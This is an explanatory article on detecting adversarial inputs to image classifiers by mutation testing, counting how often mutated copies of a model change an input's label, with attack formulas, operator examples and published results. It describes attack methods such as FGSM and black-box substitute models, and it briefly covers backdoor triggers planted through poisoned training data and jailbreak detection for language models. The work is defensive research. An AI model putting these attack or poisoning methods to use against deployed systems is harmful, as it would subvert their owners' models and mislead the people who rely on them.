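# Detecting adversarial inputs by how often mutated copies of a model change their label: the threshold problem and trained detectors

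## Adversarial inputs, detectors and mutation testing

Model mutation testing (MMT) is a method for detecting adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives them the wrong label. It makes many copies of a trained classifier, each with a small random change, and counts how many copies give an input a different label than the original does. This count tends to be higher for adversarial inputs than for clean (unmanipulated) ones, so a high count can be used to flag an input as adversarial. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, using a single cut-off to decide which inputs to flag. Later work replaced the cut-off with a trained detector, but tested it on backdoor inputs, which come from a different kind of attack.

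### The decision boundary

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units (neurons) joined by connections. Training sets the strengths of these connections, called weights. The network computes a probability for each class and labels the input with the most probable class. An image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where two classes tie for the highest probability. The label might be "3" on one side of the surface and "8" on the other.

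A classifier with two classes and a straight boundary computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, and the sign of the score decides the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest step from an input x to the boundary as −f(x)w/‖w‖², which has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input (2, 1). The score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and ‖w‖ is also 5, so the boundary is 1 unit away. The step is (−0.6, −0.8), which leads to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 0, and going any further in the same direction changes the label.

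Real networks have curved boundaries, and short steps cross those too. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a tiny network to round two numbers to 0 or 1 and compute their logical AND. For the input (1, 0.37), its output was 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. Changing the second number to 0.43, which still rounds to 0, raised the output to 0.95.

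Images are easier to attack than two-number inputs because they have many more numbers to change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this for a linear score. If the attacker shifts each of n pixels by a small amount ε, matching the sign of that pixel's weight, and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and a shift of 0.1, the score moves by 3.92, although a typical pixel contributes only 0.005.

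But the shifts have to line up. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and compared crafted changes with random ones on handwritten digits. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

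Untrained networks also have this weakness, so it does not depend on bad training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, with random weights. They proved that, with probability at least 0.95, a single step along the gradient (the direction in which the output changes fastest) flips the label. For typical inputs, the step has length of order ‖x‖/√d, where x is the input and d is the number of values in it, and essentially no shorter step could work. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions.

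### The attacks, and a different threat

Five attacks recur in the experiments on MMT. They differ in how thoroughly they minimize the change to the input, which matters because Wang and colleagues explain their method by the hypothesis that most adversarial inputs lie close to the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common measures of the size of a change: the number of pixels changed, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one pixel.

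DeepFool looks for the smallest change, measured in straight-line distance, that flips the label. It treats the boundary as straight near the current point, takes the shortest step to it, and repeats until the label flips, enlarging the change by 2% to cross the boundary. Its changes were about a fifth the size of those from FGSM, the fast method described below. The Carlini-Wagner attack also minimises the size of the change, plus a weighted penalty for not yet having reached the attacker's target class. It searches for the lowest penalty weight that still succeeds. An optional setting pushes the input deeper into the target class but makes the change larger. JSMA, the attack of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, instead tries to change as few pixels as possible, though it may change each one a lot. It picks pixels two at a time, choosing those that most raise the target class's score and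 lower the others. On handwritten digits it succeeded 97.1% of the time while changing 4.02% of the pixels on average.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does not look for the smallest change. It moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the model's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error that training is meant to reduce, θ stands for the weights and y is the correct label. The method is quick because it takes only one step, but that step may land well past the boundary. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.35, over a third of the range from black to white.

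The last attack needs no access to the model's weights. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the labels that a remote model returns. The attacker trains a substitute model on those labels and attacks the substitute. Because the two models have similar decision boundaries, many of the resulting inputs also fool the original. A model hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them. Wang and colleagues ran FGSM on their substitute, so their black-box inputs are not minimal either. These attacks are old but are still used to test detectors. *AdvScan* (2026), a detector based on power measurements, was tested on inputs from FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD, which takes many smaller FGSM steps.

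All five leave the model unchanged, so an adversarial input here is one that an attacker alters slightly at test time to make the model mislabel it. Wang and colleagues use a wider definition. They call an input "normal" only if the model labels it correctly, so unaltered test images that the model gets wrong also count as adversarial. Their results list these errors in a separate column.

A backdoor input works only if an attacker has already interfered with the model's training, for instance by adding doctored examples to the data, so that the model assigns any input with a certain trigger (say, a small yellow square in one corner) to a class the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects. A backdoor input need not lie near the decision boundary, because the model learned the link between trigger and class in training and may assign that class with high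 confidence. A detector that catches adversarial inputs may therefore miss backdoor inputs, or the reverse, and only separate tests can show whether it catches both. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports separate tests on backdoors and on adversarial inputs to an untampered model.

### Detectors and how to score them

A runtime detector works alongside a deployed model and checks each input as it arrives. It doesn't change the model, so the model remains as vulnerable to adversarial inputs as before. When the detector raises an alarm, the operator can reject the input or have someone review it.

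The alternative is to make the model itself robust. Goodfellow and colleagues added FGSM inputs to the training data, and the error rate on such inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the resulting model was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities that a first network produced, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded every time.

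*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) shows that a detector can protect a model with no robustness of its own. Under PGD, its classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, labelled none of the attacked images correctly. With a detector set to flag 5% of clean images, the system handled 99.27% of the attacked images safely, a gain that must come entirely from the detector's flags. The detector also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.49% to 88.70%.

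Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Suppose five clean inputs score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.30, and five adversarial inputs score 0.04, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
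|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 60% (3 of 5) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| 0.10 | 80% (4 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) |
| 0.035 | 100% (5 of 5) | 40% (2 of 5) |
| All thresholds together | AUROC = 0.88 | |

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUROC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the malicious input scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs. In the other three, a malicious input at 0.04 scores below clean inputs at 0.05 and 0.30, and a malicious input at 0.20 scores below the clean input at 0.30.

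AUROC compares detectors without requiring anyone to pick a threshold, so it can make a detector look good even if it would do badly in use. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), on attacks against a surgical robot, points out that AUROC can stay high even when a few clean items get very high scores, but that those items determine the threshold once someone fixes a low false positive rate. The paper's monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 158 false alarms an hour.

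*Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a detector of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model past its safety training. On the same test prompts for the model Mistral, the detector caught anywhere from 0% to 100% of one family of attacks depending on which reference examples were drawn, while its overall AUROC stayed fairly stable. Some newer work on adversarial inputs, such as *NeuroTrace* (2026), therefore also reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. AUROC also varies with the type of attack. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reached 0.982 on PGD inputs but 0.880 on FGSM inputs.

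### From testing programs to testing inputs

MMT's suspicion score comes from mutation testing, which software engineers developed to measure how good a set of tests is. The engineer makes copies of a working program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. Suppose a function returns a + b and a mutant returns a − b. A test with a = 2 and b = 0 gives 2 either way, so the mutant survives. A test with a = 2 and b = 3 gives 5 from the original and −1 from the mutant, so it "kills" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. A low score means that the tests could miss real faults of the same kind.

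Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, applied mutation testing to neural networks. They wanted to judge test data, because a network can score well simply because the test set is too easy or too narrow. A network's behaviour comes from its training rather than from hand-written rules, so they planted faults in the training data (wrong labels, for example) and in the training program, then retrained. To avoid retraining, they also defined changes that act directly on the trained network.

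They had to adjust the score because a large test set will nearly always contain some input that kills a given mutant. In their version, a test input kills a *class* of a mutant if the original network correctly assigns the input to that class and the mutant does not. The score is the number of killed classes, summed over all mutants, divided by the number of mutants times the number of classes. For example, if there are ten classes and a test set kills seven classes of one mutant and four of another, the score is 11/20, or 0.55. They checked the score on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where test sets drawn evenly from all classes scored higher in every setting than sets drawn mostly from one class. Research on the technique continues, partly to reduce the computation it needs, as in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025).

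The useful part of *DeepMutation* for detection is its remark that inputs near the original model's decision boundary are more likely to kill a mutant. The mutant's boundary differs a little from the original's, so these inputs are more likely to end up on the other side. Ma and colleagues valued such inputs because they probe the network where it is fragile.

Wang and colleagues used mutants to assess a single input, whereas *DeepMutation* had used them to assess a whole test set. They reasoned that if inputs near the boundary change label in many mutants, and most adversarial inputs lie near the boundary, then an input that changes label in many mutants is suspect. *DeepMutation* uses only inputs whose correct label is known and which the original network classifies correctly. The correct label is unknown at runtime, so Wang and colleagues compare each mutant's label with the original model's,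 whether or not that label is correct. The fraction of mutants whose label differs is the label change rate (LCR). Measuring it takes many mutants, and retraining a network for each would take too long, so they kept only the mutations that change the trained model directly, such as shuffling a neuron's weights.

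## How the mutants are made

### Avoiding retraining

Ma and colleagues defined sixteen mutation operators, the rules for making a mutant. Eight of them alter the training data or the training program, so each mutant they produce needs its own training run. Ma and colleagues therefore made only 20 mutants with each of these, compared with 50 for each operator that acts on trained weights or neurons. Wang and colleagues wanted 500 mutants for each setting they tested and ruled out retraining as too slow.

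Making mutants by retraining is slow. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which making and analysing them took more than 123 hours for a single LeNet-5, a small network that recognises digits. Changing the trained model directly is about 150 times faster, according to a measurement cited in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025). That paper's own experiments found that mutants made this way resemble real programming faults less closely than retrained ones do. The difference matters to an engineer who uses mutants as substitutes for bugs, but probably not for a detector, which only needs mutants whose decision boundaries have shifted a little.

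Wang and colleagues used four of the eight operators that act on a trained model, and said the others did not suit their networks' architecture. Two of the excluded operators deactivate or add a whole layer, which works only where the layer's input and output have the same shape. Layer operators also tend to produce trivial mutants, which almost any test exposes. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) omits layer operators for that reason, and uses three of the four operators that Wang and colleagues chose. Later detectors vary the model in other ways, for instance by pruning connections or using operators written for the language model BERT.

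### The four operators on one small layer

In a small example, a layer has two neurons, A and B, that each receive three inputs. A has the weights (4, 0, −2) and B has (1, 3, 0). Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds up the results. It then applies ReLU, an activation function that leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The network labels an image "3" if A's output is larger and "8" if B's is. For the input (2, 1, 1), A gives 8 + 0 − 2 = 6 and B gives 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, so the label is "3" by a margin of only 1.

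*Gaussian fuzzing* (GF) replaces individual weights with random numbers. Wang and colleagues draw each number from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the layer's weights. The six weights here have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so about 95% of draws fall between −3 and 5. If GF replaces A's first weight with a 2, A's output falls to 2 and the label becomes "8".

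*Weight shuffling* (WS) puts one neuron's weights in a random order. If B's weights become (0, 1, 3), its output falls to 4 and the label stays "3". Some shuffles don't change a neuron's output for a particular input. For example, reordering A's weights to (4, −2, 0) leaves its output at 6 because the second and third inputs are equal.

*Neuron switch* (NS) swaps the incoming weights of two neurons in the same layer but leaves their outgoing connections in place. If those moved too, the network would compute exactly what it did before. After the swap, A gives 5 and B gives 6, so the label becomes "8".

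*Neuron activation inverse* (NAI) multiplies all of a neuron's weights by −1. Neuron A's sum goes from 6 to −6, ReLU turns that into 0, and the label becomes "8". A neuron that was inactive because its sum was negative would become active.

| Mutant | A's weights | B's weights | Outputs of A and B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | (4, 0, −2) | (1, 3, 0) | 6 and 5 | 3 |
| GF on one weight of A | (2, 0, −2) | (1, 3, 0) | 2 and 5 | 8 |
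| WS on B | (4, 0, −2) | (0, 1, 3) | 6 and 4 | 3 |
| NS | (1, 3, 0) | (4, 0, −2) | 5 and 6 | 8 |
| NAI on A | (−4, 0, 2) | (1, 3, 0) | 0 and 5 | 8 |

Mutants are less likely to change the label of an input that is further from the boundary. For the input (3, 0, 1), the original model outputs 10 and 3. The GF mutant in the table outputs 4 and 3. The first output is still larger, so the label stays "3".

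The name "Gaussian fuzzing" covers several different rules. The original version, from Ma and colleagues, centres the random number on the old weight and lets the user choose the spread. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight 4 would nearly always stay between 3.7 and 4.3. A's output would then be at least 5.4, and the label would not change. Wang and colleagues' version ignores the old value, so it usually changes a weight much more. DeepMutation++, the successor to Ma and colleagues' tool, multiplies the weight by a random factor close to 1 and then forces the result into the range from −1 to 1 (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, *MuFF*, 2025). A result about Gaussian fuzzing in one tool may therefore not hold in another.

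### The mutation rate and the accuracy filter

In a layer of two neurons, changing one of them is drastic. Real networks have far more, and the mutation rate sets what share of them the operator changes. Wang and colleagues' MNIST model has 236 neurons, and they used rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. Fractions round up, so NAI and WS change 3, 8 or 12 neurons. Their CIFAR10 model, a version of the larger network GoogLeNet, has 7,914 neurons. They chose lower rates for it because of its size: 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007, which come to 24, 40 or 56 neurons. (In a convolutional layer, they count each slice of a kernel, the small grid of weights that slides over the image, as one neuron.)

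The other two operators apply the same rate differently. GF applies it to weights rather than neurons. The LeNet-5 that Ma and colleagues tested has 107,786 adjustable parameters, so a rate of 0.01 would change about 1,078 of them, scattered across the network. NS applies the rate to each layer separately. LeNet-5's layers have 6, 16, 120, 84 and 10 neurons, which add up to the same 236. NS needs at least two neurons in a layer to make a swap, and at a rate of 0.01 only the layer of 120 is large enough for two to be selected.

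Mutants made with the same operator at the same rate can differ greatly, because the effect depends on which neurons the operator picks. Kim and colleagues applied NAI twice to the same MNIST model and got two mutants whose accuracy differed by 44 percentage points. They also made 20 mutants of one MNIST model with each operator in DeepMutation++ and measured the share of training images that some of the 20 labelled correctly and others did not. This share was 0.28% for GF, 67% for WS, 79% for NS and 99.97% for NAI.

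Wang and colleagues therefore keep a mutant only if its accuracy on the test data is at least 90% of the original model's, so that the decision boundary does not move too far. The minimum is about 88.5% for their MNIST model, which is 98.3% accurate, and about 81.5% for their CIFAR10 model, which is 90.5% accurate. They generate mutants until 500 have passed for each operator and rate. Ma and colleagues used a looser filter, which dropped mutants that mislabelled more than 20% of the inputs that the original got right.

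### Rates that are too high or too low

If the mutation rate is too high, mutants start to relabel clean inputs too. The filter only limits this, since a mutant can pass while misclassifying about a tenth of the test images. With NAI on MNIST, the average LCR of clean inputs was 1.28% at a mutation rate of 0.01 and 3.88% at 0.05. The LCR of adversarial inputs also rose, but its ratio to the clean LCR shrank. Raising the rate further would also make more mutants fail the filter, which wastes the time spent making and testing them.

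If the rate is too low, the mutants behave just like the original, so every input has an LCR near zero and the detector can't tell adversarial inputs from clean ones. Wang and colleagues had this problem with NS on CIFAR10. At a rate of 0.003 they could not generate any mutants, probably because NS counts neurons layer by layer and picks two only if a layer has more than 333. At 0.005, the average LCR was 0.02% for clean inputs and below 1% for every kind of adversarial input. With 500 mutants, an LCR of 1% means only five changed the label.

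Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, faced a more extreme form of the problem. They wanted to rank adversarial inputs by which to try first on a model whose internals they could not see, rather than detect them at runtime. They tested two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They used the FGSM and JSMA attacks.

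They could not mutate a model they had no access to, so they trained a LeNet-5 on its outputs as a substitute, as in the black-box attack. They then generated altered inputs, added those on which the two models disagreed to the training set, and trained the LeNet-5 again. They mutated this LeNet-5 and ranked each adversarial input by how many mutants gave it a different label than the unmutated LeNet-5 did. MMT makes the same comparison, but without a substitute model.

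Rahman and Eisty had trouble with two of the four operators. At a low mutation rate, NAI produced mutants whose outputs matched the original model's on every adversarial input. WS produced mutants whose outputs matched on all inputs, including clean ones, and they cite it as an operator that can fail even at high rates. They dropped WS and kept GF, NS and NAI. Following Ma and colleagues' recommendations, they looked for a mutation rate that separated the inputs likely to fool the model from the rest. They do not report the rates they chose.

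The NAI result fits the general pattern, but the WS result is odd. Wang and colleagues also used WS on a LeNet trained on MNIST, and at a rate of only 0.01 the average LCR of FGSM inputs was 46%. The WS mutants that Kim and colleagues made also disagreed with one another on most images. Shuffling weights can therefore change a network's labels. Rahman and Eisty do not explain their result, but the cause probably lies in their code or settings. For example, the result would be the same if the program never wrote the shuffled weights back into the model.

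The 90% filter can't catch this failure because it only sets a minimum accuracy, which a perfect copy of the original would meet. A second check would be to run the mutants on known adversarial inputs and throw out any that never disagree with the original. An accuracy limit is also hard to choose by hand. Kim and colleagues point out that a badly chosen one can leave no mutants, or only mutants indistinguishable from the original.

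Kim and colleagues' tool, MuFF, automatically searches for the right amount of change. It adds a gentler operator that multiplies chosen weights by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1, so a weight can shrink but never change sign. With λ = 0.25, the weight 4 in the small layer becomes 3 and A's output falls from 6 to 4. MuFF starts with a mid-range value of λ. If the mutants perform no differently from the original, it tries a larger value, and if they are clearly worse or their accuracy varies too much, it tries a smaller one. Kim and colleagues designed MuFF to judge test sets and did not test it as a detector of adversarial inputs.

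### The cost of a set of mutants

Making a mutant that passes the filter takes seconds, whereas running one on an input takes less than a millisecond. Wang and colleagues measured both:

| Operator | MNIST: make one | MNIST: run one | CIFAR10: make one | CIFAR10: run one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF | 1.4 s | 0.3 ms | 11.9 s | 0.4 ms |
| WS | 7.7 s | 0.3 ms | 9.3 s | 0.4 ms |
| NS | 6.3 s | 0.5 ms | 9.5 s | 0.5 ms |
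| NAI | 6.2 s | 0.7 ms | 16.1 s | 0.3 ms |

Filtering the mutants takes most of the time. Changing the weights is quick, but the program also has to measure each mutant's accuracy and start again if the accuracy is too low.

A detector that makes new mutants for every input spends n × (c_g + c_f) seconds on each input, where n is the number of mutants a decision needs, c_g is the time to make one mutant, and c_f is the time to run it. With NAI on MNIST, a decision took about 69 mutants on average, or about 7 minutes per image, which is too slow for a detector that has to check inputs as they arrive.

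The mutants do not depend on the input, however, so the operator of the system can make them once, before deployment, and store them. The cost of checking m inputs is then

C(m) = m × n × c_f + n × c_g

Checking 1,000 MNIST images with one set of mutants takes about 8 minutes, with 426 seconds spent preparing the mutants and 48 seconds running them. Making new mutants for each image would take about 118 hours. A full set of 500 NAI mutants takes about 52 minutes to prepare for MNIST and a little over two hours for CIFAR10.

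Wang and colleagues say their detector can check an input within 0.1 seconds if the mutants are already stored. On average, this holds for every operator except NS on CIFAR10, which needed about 284 mutants per decision and so took 0.14 seconds. Running several mutants in parallel would shorten the wait.

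## The label change rate of clean and adversarial inputs

### The formula

As a formula, the label change rate (LCR) of an input x is:

LCR(x) = |{fᵢ ∈ F : fᵢ(x) ≠ f(x)}| / |F|

Here f is the original model, F is the set of mutants, fᵢ is one of them, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, the original model labels the input (2, 1, 1) as "3". The GF, NS and NAI mutants label it "8" and the WS mutant keeps "3", so the LCR is 3/4, or 0.75. For the input (3, 0, 1), which is further from the boundary, only the NS and NAI mutants change the label, so the LCR is 0.5. Both values are high because the layer is so small.

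The LCR counts every label change equally, regardless of the mutant's confidence in the new label or whether that label is correct. The number of mutants limits the precision. The LCR changes in steps of 0.2 percentage points with 500 mutants, and in steps of 1 point with the 100 that Rahman and Eisty made. They treat an input as insensitive if its output stays the same in 90 of the 100 mutants, an LCR of 10%.

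### The main measurement

Wang and colleagues compared seven groups of inputs for each of their two models, LeNet on MNIST and GoogLeNet on CIFAR10. The first group was 1,000 clean test images that the model labels correctly. Five groups were the adversarial inputs from 1,000 attempts at each of the five attacks. Every attempt succeeded except with Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, which produced 743 adversarial inputs. The last group was clean test images that the model mislabels, 171 from MNIST and 951 from CIFAR10, which are nearly all the errors the models make on their 10,000 test images. For each operator and mutation rate, 500 mutants labelled every input.

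The table gives the average LCR in percent at the mutation rates that Wang and colleagues later used for detection, 0.05 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR10.

| Dataset and operator | Clean, correctly labelled | Clean, mislabelled | FGSM | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | Black-box | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, NAI | 3.88 | 32.53 | 54.54 | 59.07 | 27.73 | 53.97 | 50.30 |
| MNIST, GF | 2.49 | 33.28 | 55.02 | 62.36 | 25.87 | 53.38 | 51.60 |
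| MNIST, NS | 0.89 | 19.30 | 48.91 | 56.51 | 15.87 | 46.94 | 42.69 |
| MNIST, WS | 3.83 | 26.96 | 51.46 | 57.56 | 21.03 | 50.20 | 46.37 |
| CIFAR10, NAI | 5.05 | 32.18 | 27.87 | 47.75 | 33.95 | 21.66 | 47.70 |
| CIFAR10, GF | 2.89 | 25.31 | 20.71 | 41.69 | 26.59 | 13.75 | 45.80 |
| CIFAR10, NS | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR10, WS | 2.01 | 17.00 | 12.88 | 29.42 | 18.42 | 8.49 | 32.63 |

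Correctly labelled clean images have the lowest average label change rate, including at the mutation rates that the table leaves out. Their 99% confidence interval overlaps with another group's in only one case, black-box inputs under NS on CIFAR10, where hardly any labels changed.

The size of the gap is less consistent. Wang and colleagues divide each group's average LCR by that of the correctly labelled clean images, and write that the ratio is "mostly larger than 10" and can reach 375. Their tables support "mostly" for MNIST, where the ratio exceeds 10 in 62 of 72 combinations of operator, rate and group. On CIFAR10 the ratio exceeds 10 in only 28 of 66 combinations, and in none that use NAI at a rate of 0.005, where it ranges from 4.3 for black-box inputs to 9.5 for JSMA.

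The ratio of 375 comes from NS on MNIST at a mutation rate of 0.01, where the label change rate averages 44.67% for FGSM inputs and 0.12% for clean inputs. The interval around the clean average runs from 0.05% to 0.19%, so the true ratio could be between about 235 and 890.

Wang and colleagues also write that the LCR rises with the mutation rate in all cases. The one exception is black-box inputs under WS on CIFAR10, whose LCR falls from 9.11% to 8.49% as the rate goes from 0.003 to 0.005. This may be a misprint, since the averages of the other attack groups nearly double.

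Individual inputs vary widely around these averages. For FGSM inputs under NAI on MNIST, the interval extends 2.80 points either side of the average. With 1,000 inputs, that implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, so many FGSM inputs have an LCR far below 54%.

### Why adversarial inputs change label more often

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between clean and adversarial inputs to their distance from the decision boundary. An attack that perturbs the input only slightly leaves it just past the boundary, so a mutant's label often changes because its boundary has shifted slightly.

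*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) illustrates this by holding an input fixed and changing the weights of a network's last layer by increasing amounts. At first only the margin (the gap between the scores of the leading class and the runner-up) shrinks. When the weight change reaches a critical size, the margin is zero and the input lies on the boundary. Any further change in the same direction flips the label.

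A simple model shows what follows for the LCR. Suppose each mutant adds a random amount to an input's margin m, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The label changes if the margin drops below zero, so

LCR = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With s = 1, an input with a margin of 0.25 has an LCR of 40% and one with a margin of 2 has an LCR of 2.3%, a ratio of about 18. A higher mutation rate means a larger s. With s = 2 the two LCRs are 45% and 16%, and the ratio is only 3. This matches the general pattern in the measurements, where a higher rate raises both LCRs but narrows the ratio between them.

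Two earlier experiments support the explanation. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the distance from test inputs to a model's boundary with the distance between two models' boundaries. For most pairs of models and most directions, the boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to either one. Both models therefore usually give a clean input the same label. A model and its mutant should agree even more often, because they share most of their weights.

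The other experiment, reported by Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, varied how far an attack goes. They ran two versions of an attack made of many small FGSM steps. One stopped as soon as the model mislabelled the image, and the other continued well past that point. They then switched off random neurons 50 times and measured how much the model's output varied, which is similar to running a set of mutants. On CIFAR10, the output varied more than it did for the original image in 83.4% of cases with the first version and 4.0% with the second. On MNIST the figures were 99.2% and 60.7%. Attacks that aim for high confidence exploit this drop in variation.

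Some adversarial inputs are detectable without being unusually close to the boundary. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) studied the PGD attack, which in their setup limited the change to each pixel but did not look for the smallest change. On CIFAR10, the average distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for PGD inputs and 0.27 for the original images. On average, the PGD inputs crossed the boundary 43% of the way along their path from the original image and then continued past it. Roth and colleagues still detected 95% of them, with 0.8% false positives, by adding random noise to the input and measuring how the class scores changed. The noise tended to push adversarial inputs back towards their original class but moved clean inputs in no particular direction.

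Mutations may have a similar effect. In the simple model the LCR can't exceed 50%, because a random shift is as likely to increase the margin as to reduce it. JSMA inputs on MNIST have an average LCR of 59% with NAI and 62% with GF, so these mutations must reduce the margin more often than they increase it.

Distance to the boundary probably explains much of the effect, but not all of it, because the order of the attacks only partly fits. On CIFAR10, DeepFool inputs have a high LCR, as expected of an attack that looks for the shortest step, and FGSM and black-box inputs have the lowest. On MNIST, however, Carlini-Wagner inputs have the lowest average LCR of the five attacks, although that attack also minimises the change. FGSM, which takes a large fixed step, has about twice the LCR of Carlini-Wagner. Wang and colleagues note that Carlini-Wagner inputs stand out less but do not say why.

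### Clean inputs that the model mislabels

The mislabelled clean images have an average LCR of about 32% under NAI on both datasets, even though no attacker has altered them. This follows from the boundary explanation, because a model tends to mislabel images that it barely separates from another class, and those images lie near the boundary.

The label change rate (LCR) measures how fragile a label is, whatever the reason. This can be useful, since an operator may want a warning about any label that is likely to be wrong. It also causes false alarms, because a clean image that the model labels correctly by a narrow margin will have a high LCR.

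Wang and colleagues exclude misclassified inputs from their clean averages. A deployed detector would also receive these inputs, so the gap between clean and adversarial LCRs would be narrower in use than their results suggest. Including misclassified images in proportion to how often they occur raises the average LCR of clean CIFAR10 images under NAI from 5.05% to about 7.6%, and lowers the ratio of the FGSM average to the clean average from 5.5 to 3.7. On MNIST, where errors are rarer, the clean average rises only from 3.88% to about 4.4%. Wang and colleagues say that the method works better the more accurate the model is.

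### nMutant: changing the input instead of the model

Four of the five people who developed MMT had first tried a version that leaves the model alone. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, introduced this method, nMutant, in May 2018. It makes many slightly altered copies of an image, for instance by changing the lighting or covering a small rectangle, and runs them through the original model. The image's sensitivity is the share of copies that get a new label:

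κ(x) = |{x′ ∈ X(x) : f(x′) ≠ f(x)}| / |X(x)|

Here X(x) is the set of altered copies of the input x. The detector needs only the labels that the model returns, so it also works when the model's weights are secret, and it doesn't require making or storing mutants.

The experiments used up to 500 images per group and 1,000 altered copies of each image. With the smallest alterations on MNIST, the average sensitivity was 0.13% for correctly labelled clean images and 3.68% for mislabelled ones. The attacks ranged from 4.86% for FGSM to 10.41% for Carlini-Wagner, which stands out least under MMT. Adversarial inputs were harder to separate from clean ones on CIFAR10. Carlini-Wagner inputs averaged 54.06% and JSMA inputs 69.27%, but the confidence interval for clean images reached 24.18%.

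Wang and colleagues argued that nMutant works because adversarial inputs are rare. The model correctly labels most images close to any given image. A small random change to an adversarial image therefore often restores the correct label, while such a change to a clean image rarely makes it adversarial.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) applied 2,000 random changes to each image, all about ten times as large as the smallest successful attack. Only 4.15% of them made the network mislabel a picture of a cat, and 0.2% a picture of an aeroplane. The decision boundary is close to such images in only one or a few directions, which an attack can find but random changes usually miss.

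Researchers still use the approach. In *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slid a mask across CIFAR10 images and found that the model's confidence fluctuated significantly more for adversarial images than for clean ones. They made the adversarial images with nine attacks.

### How well the LCR separates the groups

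A large gap between averages does not guarantee that a detector can tell individual inputs apart, so Wang and colleagues computed the AUROC of the LCR for each group against the correctly labelled clean images. They compared their four operators with two baselines, nMutant and the detector of Feinman and colleagues. The latter combines how much the model's output varies when neurons are switched off with a measure of how far an input lies from the training data of its predicted class.

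| Dataset and group | Feinman detector | nMutant | NAI | GF | NS | WS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.906 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.955 | 0.965 |
| MNIST, JSMA | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 0.979 | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.923 |
| MNIST, black-box | – | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.973 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | – | – | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
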